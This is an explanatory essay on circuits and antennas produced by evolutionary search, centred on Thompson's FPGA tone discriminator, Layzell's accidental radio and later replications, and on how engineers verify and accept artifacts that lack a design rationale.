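# Evolved circuits and antennas as precedents for accepting undesigned artifacts

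## What an undesigned artifact is and what engineers check before accepting one

An undesigned artifact is an object whose detailed form came from an automated search that scored candidates, rather than from a person working it out. The two best-known examples are electronic. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two tones apart. In 2006 NASA flew an evolved antenna on the three small spacecraft of its Space Technology 5 mission. Both worked, but neither came with the explanation engineers normally supply of why each part is there.

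Engineers justify a product partly by explaining it, so a missing explanation matters. A reviewer of a flight computer sees drawings, calculations and reasons as well as test results, and relies on the reasons for whatever the tests don't cover. Automated search can produce working artifacts that have no such reasons behind them. In *Genetic Algorithms* (2010), a reprint of a 1992 magazine article, Holland, who invented the method, counts it as part of the appeal that a program bred this way may do its job although nobody fully understands how it is put together. Whoever decides whether to use the result needs to know what other evidence could replace the missing reasons, and how much that evidence can show.

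### How a genetic algorithm works

The search is usually a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best, with random changes. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) write in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that several computer scientists tried evolution as an engineering tool in the 1950s and 1960s. Holland's version, developed at the University of Michigan over the 1960s and 1970s, added the recombination of whole populations and a theory of why it should work.

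A toy example of the steps uses a box with eight switches and a lamp. Each switch in its correct position adds one unit of brightness, so the brightness ranges from 0 to 8. The engineer can read the brightness but does not know the correct setting. A setting is written as eight bits, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and the correct setting is 11100110.

1. **Population.** The program starts with random settings, say 10000100, 11111111, 01001001 and 00011000.
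2. **Score.** It tries each one and reads the lamp: 5, 5, 2 and 1. The rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a number is the fitness function.
3. **Selection.** It draws parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. If the odds are proportional to the score, each of the first two settings has a 5 in 13 chance on every draw, and the last has 1 in 13.
4. **Crossover.** It cuts two parents at a random point and swaps the pieces. Cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit gives 10011111 and 11100100, an example from Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*. The first child scores only 3. The second scores 7, better than either parent.
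5. **Mutation.** Now and then it flips a bit. If it happens to flip the seventh bit of 11100100, the result is 11100110 and the lamp is at full brightness.

The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats from the scoring step. Real runs are slower than this one. Mitchell gives a typical mutation rate of about one in a thousand per bit and a typical length of 50 to 500 generations or more. Real search spaces are also far larger. Eight switches have only 256 settings, which anyone could try by hand. In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot must find its way through a room in at most 100 moves. Each move takes two bits, so there are 2<sup>200</sup> possible routes, or roughly 10<sup>60</sup>.

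Holland argues that so few trials suffice because each string tests many patterns at once. The string 11011001 tests the pattern of all strings that begin with 11, and also the pattern of all strings that begin and end with 1. Patterns whose members score above average are copied more. Crossover breaks some patterns more often than others. In a six-bit string, a random cut falls inside the pattern 10\*\*\*\* one time in five, and inside 1\*\*\*\*1 every time. Compact patterns therefore tend to survive and combine. Mitchell and Forrest note that researchers were already debating how useful this theory was.

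Even if the theory is right, it explains the search but not the product. None of the five steps includes a reason for the seventh switch to be up. The log of a run doesn't help much either, because it records which candidates scored well but not why. Mitchell also points out that two runs with different random seeds will generally differ in their details.

### What the engineer still decides

An "undesigned" artifact still depends on several decisions people make before the search starts. The first is how to encode a candidate. Holland observes that mating or mutating the text of a program in FORTRAN, a conventional programming language, would usually not produce a program at all, so someone has to devise an encoding in which small changes still yield a working candidate. That encoding determines what the building blocks are and what the search can never produce. In the robot problem, a person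 decided that the robot has four moves and set the limit at 100.

The engineer also writes the fitness function, which determines what the search rewards. Mitchell's robot is scored on its distance to the exit at the end of the route, with no penalty for scraping along the walls. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007), a survey from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a more careful example. In a search for the joint positions of a snake-like robot arm, the score included penalties for bringing a joint near its limit or taking the arm outside its workspace. Somebody had to think of those hazards before the score could include them. A requirement that nobody writes into the score or the constraints does not influence the search, and the winner may meet or violate it by accident.

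Engineers also choose the population size, the mutation rate, when to stop and which candidate to keep. Mitchell says that success often depends greatly on such details. The search supplies the particular arrangement, such as which bits are 1, which cells connect to which, or where a wire bends. "Undesigned" refers to that arrangement, and much of the work around it is ordinary engineering.

### Where the scoring happens and when the search stops

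Where candidates are scored also affects what a later reviewer can conclude. *Going Back to our Roots*, a position paper on biologically inspired computing by Timmis, Amos and colleagues, distinguishes extrinsic evolution, in which software simulates every candidate and only the winner goes onto hardware, from intrinsic evolution, in which every candidate runs on the real device. Intrinsic evolution became practical with the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring an engineer sets by loading configuration bits. Genetic algorithms already work on strings of bits, so they are well suited to FPGAs.

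In robotics, testing on real machines and testing in simulation both have drawbacks. Sofge and colleagues list the problems with real machines: evolution needs many trials, batteries run down, hardware fails, and an early, incompetent controller may damage the robot or hurt a bystander. Most researchers in the field therefore evolved controllers in simulation, but a controller that succeeds there may fail on a real robot with noisy sensors. Sofge and colleagues describe two attempts to close this gap by adding noise to the simulated sensors. The first found that too much noise was better than too little, because it encouraged more general solutions. A later study found that unreasonably high noise was also harmful, because solutions could evolve that relied on the noise.

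That second finding applies well beyond robots, because a search can exploit any regularity in its scoring environment, including ones the engineer didn't intend. If candidates are scored in simulation, the real object may not behave like the model. Scoring on hardware removes that doubt for the device and conditions used in the search, but the result may still depend on something peculiar to them.

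The other distinction is between an *evolved* artifact and an *evolvable* one. As Timmis and colleagues use the terms, the search for evolved hardware ends when it finds a good enough individual, and the result is then as static as most human designs. Evolvable hardware keeps changing in use. If a component fails, performance drops, and the continuing search restores it to an acceptable level over some number of generations. That is attractive for a machine nobody can repair, but it complicates testing, because a test result describes only the configuration on the chip at the time. Thompson's circuit and the NASA antenna are the easier case, because both were evolved and then fixed, so their designs did not change after engineers tested them.

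### What a design rationale is for

A design rationale records why each part of an artifact is the way it is and which requirement it serves. Traceability is the set of documented links from each requirement to the design elements that meet it and the tests that check it. The glossary of NASA's systems engineering handbook defines bidirectional traceability as the ability to trace any requirement up to its parent and down to the requirements derived from it. Some derived requirements come from constraints that the chosen architecture imposes, and the team records and checks these too.

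Conventional chip design produces much of this record as a by-product. In the process that Timmis and colleagues describe, an engineer writes the circuit in a hardware description language, and software simulates that description against the functional specification. A synthesis tool turns the description into a circuit, and a second simulation checks that the circuit still does the same thing. After other tools have placed and routed the components, the team analyses the timing and finally tries the programmed chip in its target system. If any stage fails, the engineer revises the original description. A reviewer can always compare the bits with a readable text that states what the circuit is supposed to do, but no such text exists for bits that come straight from a genetic algorithm.

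The record lets a reviewer reason about conditions that nobody tested. In its handbook's chapter on verification, NASA notes that testing produces data "at discrete points" under controlled conditions, whereas analysis uses mathematical models to predict whether a design is suitable. Suppose the slowest signal path in a conventional circuit takes 7 nanoseconds at 20 °C, the clock allows 10, and the delay grows by 0.2 percent per degree. At 80 °C the path will take about 7.8 nanoseconds, so a reviewer who trusts the model of the gates can accept operation at that temperature even if the laboratory tested only up to 40 °C. An evolved circuit with no clock has no timing budget to check. Even if it has passed the same tests at 20 and 40 °C, the reviewer cannot be sure that it works at 30 °C without a reason to think its behaviour changes smoothly between the two measurements.

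Analysis in NASA's sense needs a model of how the object behaves, but nobody needs to have intended that behaviour. The same physics applies to a bent wire whether an engineer or a search program picked the angles. Engineers can therefore sometimes work out how an artifact functions even when there were never any reasons for its form. This is hard when the artifact depends on effects outside the models its reviewers have. Undesigned artifacts also tend to be harder to assess by comparison with earlier products. NASA counts similarity to a "heritage product" as a form of analysis, but few products with a service record resemble an unfamiliar shape.

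Evolved artifacts are only partly traceable. An engineer can still link a requirement to a term in the fitness function and to a test of the finished object, but not to a particular cell in a circuit or bend in an antenna.

### Verification, qualification, acceptance and certification

People often run these four words together. NASA's handbook keeps them apart.

| Term | What it establishes | How often |
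|---|---|---|
| Verification | The system meets all its specified requirements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration | Once per design |
| Qualification | The design works with the expected margin at the extremes of its environment | Once per design |
| Acceptance | The workmanship of this unit conforms to the design that already passed | Every flight unit |
| Certification | The certifying authority has audited the evidence for flight or use | Once per design |

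According to the handbook, verification and qualification are done once, provided the design does not change. An evolved artifact can meet that condition, but an evolvable one cannot, because its design is meant to keep changing.

Most of the checks in the first three rows don't require anyone to explain why the design works. A laboratory can measure an evolved antenna against its specification and test it under vibration, heat and cold, and a workshop can check each copy against a drawing. Qualification does require some understanding, because engineers test at the extremes of the expected environment and infer that the design will also work in the conditions between them. This inference is so routine for familiar products that people rarely notice it, but somebody has to defend it for an undesigned artifact.

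Acceptance also has a wider meaning than the one in the table, and it matters more for these cases. It is the decision, by whoever bears the risk, that a particular item may be used. NASA's glossary has a similar term, "acceptable risk", for a risk that the project, its governing authority and its customers understand and agree to without further mitigation. The decision can rest on any mix of evidence that satisfies the people making it. It also depends on the stakes, since more doubt is acceptable on a mission with a backup than on an airliner.

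Certification also has two meanings. In the handbook it is an audit within NASA's own process, while in regulated industries it is an authority's formal finding that a product meets a published standard or regulation. Neither the antenna nor Thompson's circuit was certified in the regulatory sense. The mission team tested the antenna and approved it for their own spacecraft, which makes it a precedent for acceptance by an informed owner. Thompson's circuit never left the laboratory and is a precedent for investigation. Using these two cases to support "certifying" evolved hardware therefore uses the word loosely.

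A trained neural network raises the same question. Its engineers choose the architecture, the training data and the score, and an optimization procedure adjusts the network's weights, of which large models have billions, until the score is good. No document gives the reason for a particular weight or ties it to a requirement. In 1995 Mitchell grouped neural-network research with evolutionary computation as examples of a "bottom-up" approach, in which people encode simple rules and complex behaviour emerges from them. Someone who has to approve a network can test it and try to work out its mechanism, but has no designer to ask why it is built the way it is.

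## Experiments with circuits evolved on physical chips

Thompson ran his search on a real chip and gave it almost no rules about what a circuit should look like. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes the experiment from the first random bits to a working circuit, and then what happened when he heated the chip, cooled it and moved the circuit to a different part of it.

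About a year earlier, Thompson and two colleagues at Sussex, Harvey and Husbands, had made the case for dropping the usual rules of circuit design. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* argues that many of these rules exist to help the designer. People divide a complex system into modules that interact as little as possible to make it manageable, and they tie the modules to a common clock so that they can analyse the result. A search that only measures the finished behaviour needs neither the modules nor the clock. The paper supports this argument with a small robot, whose evolved controller used echoes from two sonars to drive two motors and keep the robot away from walls. The controller used only a few bits of memory and a few flip-flops, which are one-bit stores, and it tolerated a memory bit stuck at 0 or 1.

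### The chip and the task

The chip in the 1996 experiment was an early test version of the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 logic cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner. Each of those 100 cells could compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, on signals from its four neighbours. It could also pass a neighbour's signal straight across. Eighteen configuration bits set each cell's behaviour, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, because every internal connection runs one way and two outputs can never drive the same wire. This meant the genetic algorithm could try any string without anyone checking it first.

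The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks between one rising edge and the next. A resistor and a capacitor would also work, because a capacitor charges at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any component outside the chip, so the circuit had to measure time with its cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds. At 5 nanoseconds per cell, one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts as long as 200,000 cell delays. Thompson recalls that many people thought the task impossible.

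### How Thompson scored the candidates

The search followed the same steps as the lamp example in the previous section, with a population of 50. Thompson copied the best circuit of each generation unchanged into the next and bred the other 49 from parents drawn by rank. On average, the top-ranked circuit had twice as many offspring as the median one. Crossover happened with probability 0.7, and each child received an average of 2.7 mutations, about one for every 670 bits.

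The mutation rate came from a theory by Inman Harvey and some trial and error. Thompson and colleagues explain that selection holds a population close to its best string while mutation scatters it. Above a critical rate, the population disperses and the search becomes random. Harvey borrowed the formula for that rate from Eigen and Schuster's work on molecular evolution. For a very large population without crossover, it is ln σ / *l* per bit, where *l* is the length of the string and σ measures how strongly selection favours the best string over the rest. If σ is 2 and all 1,800 bits matter, the critical rate is about 0.7 mutations per string. Bits that have no effect raise the rate, to about 2.8 if only a quarter of the bits matter.

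To score a candidate, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and had a tone generator play ten tones to the input, five at each frequency, in random order and without gaps. Each tone lasted half a second. During each one an analogue integrator added up the output voltage, which gave a reading i<sub>t</sub> for tone number t. The score was:

fitness = (1/10) × | k<sub>1</sub> × (sum of i<sub>t</sub> over the 1 kHz tones) − k<sub>2</sub> × (sum of i<sub>t</sub> over the 10 kHz tones) |

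A circuit scores well if its average output voltage for a 1 kHz tone differs greatly from its average for a 10 kHz tone. The score uses the absolute value of this difference, so either tone can produce the high output.

The search failed without the two constants, 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973. A plain wire from input to output can't tell the tones apart, and its average output should be the same for both, but the integrator read about 0.7 percent more for the 1 kHz tone. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this measuring error gave plain wires a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. He then chose the constants so that a plain wire scores zero. An earlier scoring rule had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, so it gave no credit for the very small improvements that this kind of search has to build on.

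Testing a circuit on ten half-second tones takes five seconds. Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations requires 250,000 evaluations, which take 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. That fits the two to three weeks Thompson reports for the whole experiment, during which he worked on something else. The search tried at most 250,000 of about 10<sup>542</sup> possible strings.

### From a constant output to a working circuit

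An oscilloscope on the output pin let Thompson watch the best circuit of each generation.

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high half | Copy of the input, with the same ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
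| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

None of the first 50 random circuits could do any part of the task. The best one output a constant 5 volts regardless of the input, and it scored slightly above zero only because of noise.

The change between generations 1,100 and 1,400 could raise the score, even though it replaced a tidy half-solution with ragged output and so looks like a setback. The formula measures the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, with no penalty for ragged waveforms. A steady 5 volts for one tone and a copied square wave for the other average 5 and 2.5 volts, a difference of 2.5. An output that was high 80 percent of the time for one tone and 20 percent for the other would average 4 and 1 volts, a difference of 3. By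 generation 2,800 the polarity had also reversed, which did not affect the score because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference. Thompson thinks it wise to leave such choices open, since a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect in a photograph of the screen, but rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100. Nothing visible changed in the last several hundred generations. Thompson took the best individual of generation 5,000 as the finished circuit. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as soon as the tone changed, and only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to that output.

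### Why gates without a clock are analogue parts

The ripple at generation 220 was a small oscillation just below the normal voltage for a logical 1, a level that digital designs don't use. It was faster than the chip's logic can switch, and Thompson concluded that the cells were no longer working as logic gates in the usual sense.

A logic gate is a small group of transistors with very high gain. Its output can take any voltage between 0 and 5 volts, but the gain quickly drives it to one end of that range, and engineers treat the two ends as 0 and 1. This simplification holds as long as each output has time to settle before the inputs change. Designers usually guarantee that with a clock, so that when a signal loops back to the gate it came from, the new value takes effect only at the next tick.

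Suppose three inverters are connected in a ring, and each turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 after a delay of 5 nanoseconds. Logic gives no consistent answer for the ring's state, because a signal that goes round once comes back reversed. A real ring oscillates, and each full cycle takes two trips round, or 30 nanoseconds. Its frequency depends on the transistors, the wiring, the temperature and the supply voltage, none of which appears in a logic diagram. Thompson's search could build any number of loops, and the finished circuit contains many.

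The circuit looks digital only from outside, because the score rewarded outputs of 0 and 5 volts. Thompson notes that an engineer designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the work. Engineers avoid this by dividing a design into modules. Thompson claims that his circuit uses much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, though he admits that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

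### Heat, relocation and a second chip

The search scored every candidate circuit in one corner of one chip, in a room whose temperature drifted over the weeks. The chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range.

Thompson first tested the circuit at other frequencies. At 31.2 °C the output stayed at a steady 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and at a steady 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz. In between it pulsed, and spent more time low as the frequency fell. Evolution had used only two tones, at exactly 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, so the circuit did more than what it was scored on. Both tones were some distance from the range where the output became unsteady.

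Thompson then put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, which raised the case to 43.0 °C. He later cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. The whole frequency response shifted each time. When the chip was hot, its output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When it was cold, its output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. This did not surprise him, because the circuit's only time reference is the speed of its own parts, which changes with temperature.

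The circuit still gave the right output most of the time when tested about 7 degrees above the band and about 3 degrees below it. An engineer would much prefer this gradual failure to a sudden one. However, three temperatures are too few to show how the circuit behaves at 0 °C or 70 °C.

Thompson also expected differences between pieces of silicon to cause trouble. Cells of the same design vary slightly in their delays and capacitances, and a circuit with no clock might depend on the exact values. To test this, he loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original corner lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations in the new region, about seven hours of testing, the search had found a perfect circuit again. When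 he moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

The quick recovery depended on having a population of circuits and continuing the search. Someone who had kept only the best circuit would have been left with the 7 percent loss. This matters for acceptance because a customer normally receives one fixed design, not fifty variants and a test bench.

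Thompson's group later loaded the finished circuit onto a second XC6216 that had not been used in the evolution, and its performance dropped. Popular accounts often say the circuit would not work on any other chip, which overstates the result. Some also give 37 logic gates instead of Thompson's 32 cells, or call the tone discriminator a radio or a voice recogniser. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a 2021 item in the electronics press, speculates about a future FPGA that evolves its own circuit, which could then work only on that chip and in one place on it. Thompson measured a 7 percent loss in performance when his circuit was moved to another place on the same chip.

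### Scoring on several chips at once

A circuit that works across the temperatures that prevailed during its evolution might work across a wider range if those conditions were varied on purpose. Thompson ended his paper with a plan to take about ten XC6216 chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps and vary their supply voltages. Every candidate would run on all ten chips, and its score would depend on how well it did under all the conditions. Testing on ten chips would take no longer than testing on one because they could run in parallel. He did not promise success, since no set of tests can cover every combination of chip, temperature and voltage.

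Later researchers cite Thompson (1998), *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, for a test rig he named the Evolvatron. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, describe it as a controlled environment that exposed candidate circuits to a range of conditions during evolution, in the hope of making the final circuit more robust.

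*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) followed up on the tone experiment. Silva and Floriano (2009), two students at the University of São Paulo, summarised it in lecture slides titled *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*. The task was again to separate 1 kHz from 10 kHz with a 10 by 10 block of cells, but each candidate now ran on four FPGAs at the same time. The search was also simpler, in that it kept a single circuit, made three random changes and undid them if the score fell.

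Unlike the 1996 score, the new one subtracted a penalty when the output switched repeatedly during a single tone, and it counted only the worst of the four chips. A circuit that scored 0.95 on three chips and 0.20 on the fourth would therefore receive 0.20 rather than its average of 0.76. This removed any benefit from a trick that worked on only some of the chips.

Thompson and Layzell also made a clock available, which complicates the comparison. The search could set each cell to use it or not. A clock provides an outside time reference, and Thompson had attributed the temperature drift in 1996 to the lack of one. The second task was therefore easier in the respect that mattered most for robustness.

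Silva and Floriano report that the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly, even when the temperature varied, and that nobody could explain exactly why. Robustness therefore seems to have been achievable to a degree. But the evidence is second-hand, and the students give neither a temperature range nor a result for a fifth chip. A prospective user would care most about the fifth chip, because every unit sold would contain a chip not used in the search.

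Another approach is to accept that a circuit suits one range of temperatures and evolve a replacement when conditions change. Tech Briefs describes a proposal to do this for space electronics, which may have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C. When a temperature change degrades a circuit, a genetic algorithm would connect and disconnect components until it found a configuration that restored performance. This is evolvable hardware and has the testing problem described in the previous section.

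### Oscillators that satisfied the score in another way

Researchers at Bell Labs used FPGAs to evolve oscillators, circuits whose output repeats at a chosen frequency. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports circuits that seemed to match their target frequencies closely but were running at harmonics, which are whole multiples of the target. The measurement could not tell the two apart because of an effect called aliasing. If a detector samples a line 8,000 times a second, for example, a 9 kHz signal gives the same readings as a 1 kHz signal. The circuits' frequencies also changed with the temperature and the piece of silicon used.

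*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell on how new kinds of sensor might evolve, describes a stranger case. Layzell had built a board, the "evolvable motherboard", on which a computer could connect components in any combination through a grid of electronic switches. He ran an evolutionary search for a 25 kHz oscillator, with ten transistors available. Engineers normally set such a frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build on a chip, and he wanted to see whether evolution could produce the oscillator without one.

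Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. In his first trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to work with. He therefore gave some credit for any output signal, even noise. The score was:

fitness = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − | f<sub>target</sub> − f |)

Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest frequency readings are f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. If f was 60 Hz or less, the candidate got only the amplitude term. Layzell set this limit so that the detector would not count the 50 Hz hum of the British mains as an oscillation.

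The constant k was set so that a perfect 25 kHz signal earned 3 points for its frequency. A 20 kHz signal whose lowest reading was 90 percent of its highest would earn about 2.2. The score did not depend on where the signal came from.

Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of oscillating, and the waves were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. In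 many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close, and it stayed up until the person moved the hand away or touched earth.

Layzell had excluded mains hum but had not thought of radio. Anyone who writes a scoring function for a search on real hardware is in roughly the same position. They can block the shortcuts they foresee, and they find the others by inspecting the highest-scoring designs afterwards, as he did with the oscilloscope.

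In his earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because current leaked to ground through its 10-megaohm input. Layzell confirmed this explanation by simulating such a circuit with a resistor representing the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked too. Another group of oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. With the iron on or off, they started again if the computer reloaded them by setting the switches in the original order, but not in any other order. Bird and Layzell suspect that only that order produced some initial condition the circuits needed, such as a stored charge.

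The successful oscillators also showed such dependence. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected in the real circuit did not oscillate.

Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained evolution on hardware may exploit any physical property of its surroundings that can influence the circuit. The radio could not have evolved in a simulator unless the programmer had included radio waves. Simulation prevents this kind of surprise but allows others, such as circuits that rely on errors in the model. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many first-hand accounts of both kinds in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), including searches that exploited bugs in a simulator or gaps in the scoring.

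The same freedom made Thompson's circuit and the ten real oscillators possible, because the search could use stray effects that designers normally suppress. Bird and Layzell note that tighter constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would give up the possible advantages of unconventional design. Without those constraints, a reviewer has to consider many possible causes of a circuit's behavior, including the chip, the power supply, the measuring instruments and any other device that was switched on in the room.

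### The method on newer chips

Work of this kind on FPGAs stopped soon after Thompson's experiments. Whitley and colleagues attribute this to the loss of suitable chips. Xilinx discontinued its XC6200 series, for which it had published what each configuration bit does. Manufacturers moved to undocumented and encrypted formats, so researchers could no longer evolve a circuit bit by bit. Others in the field have pointed to weaknesses of the method itself, such as long evaluation times and the difficulty of scaling up to larger circuits, which may also have contributed.

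Such experiments became possible again after Wolf and Lasser reverse-engineered the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA, and showed their work publicly in 2015. Whitley and colleagues used this chip to repeat some of the early experiments. Their circuits had no clock and occupied 96 logic blocks, close to Thompson's 100 cells. Because the blocks of a modern chip have many more settings than Thompson's cells, they restricted each block to signals from its immediate neighbours and a single logic function. Loading one candidate circuit took about 3.5 seconds.

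Before evolving any circuits, the researchers measured how much the chips differed. They designed an oscillator by hand, a long loop through the logic blocks, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Differences between chips therefore affect any circuit timed by raw gate delays, including one designed by a person.

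Whitley and colleagues then evolved a pulse oscillator with a population of 50. The score was 1 divided by the gap between the target number of pulses per second and the number a microcontroller counted. After 70 generations the best circuit scored 0.25, meaning it was four pulses off, and five generations later it reached the maximum. An oscilloscope showed that the winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the counter registered a pulse each time the voltage came back up. When they measured the circuit again, its rate was off by as much as 100 Hz in either direction. One explanation they suggest is that counting pulses over a single second does too little to enforce even spacing.

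On two of three other chips of the same model, this circuit produced no output. On the third, it produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to about 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned after cooling. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up to near its usual temperature.

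These failures are much worse than any Thompson reported for the tone discriminator, and closer to the popular version of his story. But they come from one circuit on three chips, and that circuit was already unstable on the chip where it evolved. The two experiments can't give a general rate of failure, but they support the narrower point that anyone who accepts such an artifact has to test every unit, because a result from one chip may not hold for the next.

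Whitley and colleagues acknowledge that most work in the field now scores candidates in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every device they make. They argue that this approach fails to use helpful peculiarities of individual chips. They cite Takahashi and colleagues, who in 2006 used evolution to adjust chips after manufacture so that parts with slightly misaligned clock signals ran in step. Elektor mentions another use that deliberately depends on the individual chip, in which engineers derive an identification code from its manufacturing variations.

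## Taking an evolved circuit apart to see whether it can be trusted

When the tone discriminator was finished, Thompson did not know which parts it needed to function. To rule out parts that could not matter, he first traced every path through the wires and cells that ended at the output pin and deleted everything that was not on one. He assumed that any input to a cell could affect its output, even if the cell's logical function ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how these cells behave in loops without a clock. About half of the cells and wires remained.

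### Finding the cells that matter

A cell can have a path to the circuit's output without affecting how the circuit works. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson clamped cells, forcing their outputs to constant values, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Each cell contained a flip-flop that the evolved circuits had not used. The computer could store a 0 or a 1 in it, protect it from further change and make it the source of the cell's output. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell to a random value and measured the circuit's score. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

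Every measurement contained some noise, so Thompson made these tests longer than the ones used during evolution. They still missed the effect of some cells in the top-left corner. For example, if a test cannot detect a loss below 0.1 percent, and clamping each of eight cells lowers the score by 0.05 percent, a program that compares each score only with the previous one will clamp all eight without detecting the total loss of 0.4 percent. Thompson settled these cases by hand, using several automatic runs as a guide and watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after adding a clamp, in case it had caused an occasional spike.

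He could hold 68 of the 100 cells constant at once without harming the circuit, which left 32 that he could not clamp. His search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so it can't prove that 32 is the minimum.

Some of the 32 cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses in the output or a slight delay when the tone changed. Two active connections passed through a grey cell at the bottom right, but the result of its own logic function went nowhere. When Thompson held that result constant, the circuit performed much worse. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer simplifying the design from its wiring diagram would have removed these cells as unused and damaged the circuit.

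Selection may explain why the circuit has so few working cells. Thompson had found earlier that genetic algorithms of this kind can favour circuits that most mutations don't harm. Relying on fewer cells can make a circuit less vulnerable, because a mutation in a cell that does nothing has no effect.

### Why analyse a circuit that already works

Clamping had shown which cells mattered but not what they did. In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published a much longer investigation of the same circuit. They argued that even an engineer who only wants a working circuit can benefit from analysing it.

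Their main reason was that researchers make each fitness test as short as they can, because testing takes up most of an evolutionary run. A fault that occurs on average once a day would show up in about one in 17,000 of Thompson's five-second tests, so the search has almost no chance to select against it.

Some long-term faults come from the slow ageing of the transistors or from outside causes such as temperature changes and electrical noise. Others can arise without any of these, because even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then switch abruptly to a different pattern, permanently or temporarily. Thompson and Layzell note that one can build circuits that are certain to do this eventually. If evolution produced such a circuit, it would get the same score as a sound one.

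In *Evolution of circuits in hardware and the evolvability of artificial development*, a 2010 doctoral thesis at the University of York, Kuyucu writes that circuits evolved on real hardware are guaranteed to work, but that evolving digital circuits this way can cause reliability problems. Both claims can be true because the guarantee applies only to what the tests covered.

Thompson and Layzell asked narrower questions about the circuit's fitness for use instead of asking whether anyone understood it. The most important was whether its behaviour could change over a long period. They did not try to explain the whole circuit by saying what each part is for, because an evolved circuit may have no parts with separate functions.

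### Tools for an unfamiliar circuit

Watching a circuit do its normal job reveals little about its mechanism. The search selected it for producing the specified output, so any two successful circuits will look much alike from outside. An analyst has to look inside the circuit or put it under conditions that evolution never used. Thompson and Layzell list these methods:

| Method | What the analyst does |
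|---|---|
| Probing | Connects an internal signal to an outside pin and measures it, which may disturb the circuit or stop it working |
| Abnormal conditions | Changes the input, temperature or supply voltage, replaces parts, or injects signals |
| Mathematics | Applies standard theory to any part of the circuit that is simple enough |
| Simulation | Models the circuit in software, where a mismatch suggests that the real circuit relies on something the model lacks |
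| Rebuilding | Makes the same circuit from separate small chips, whose connections are easy to reach |
| Power consumption | Measures the supply current, which in most chips depends on how fast the internal voltages change |
| Radio emissions | Uses a tuned receiver to pick up rapidly changing signals inside the chip |
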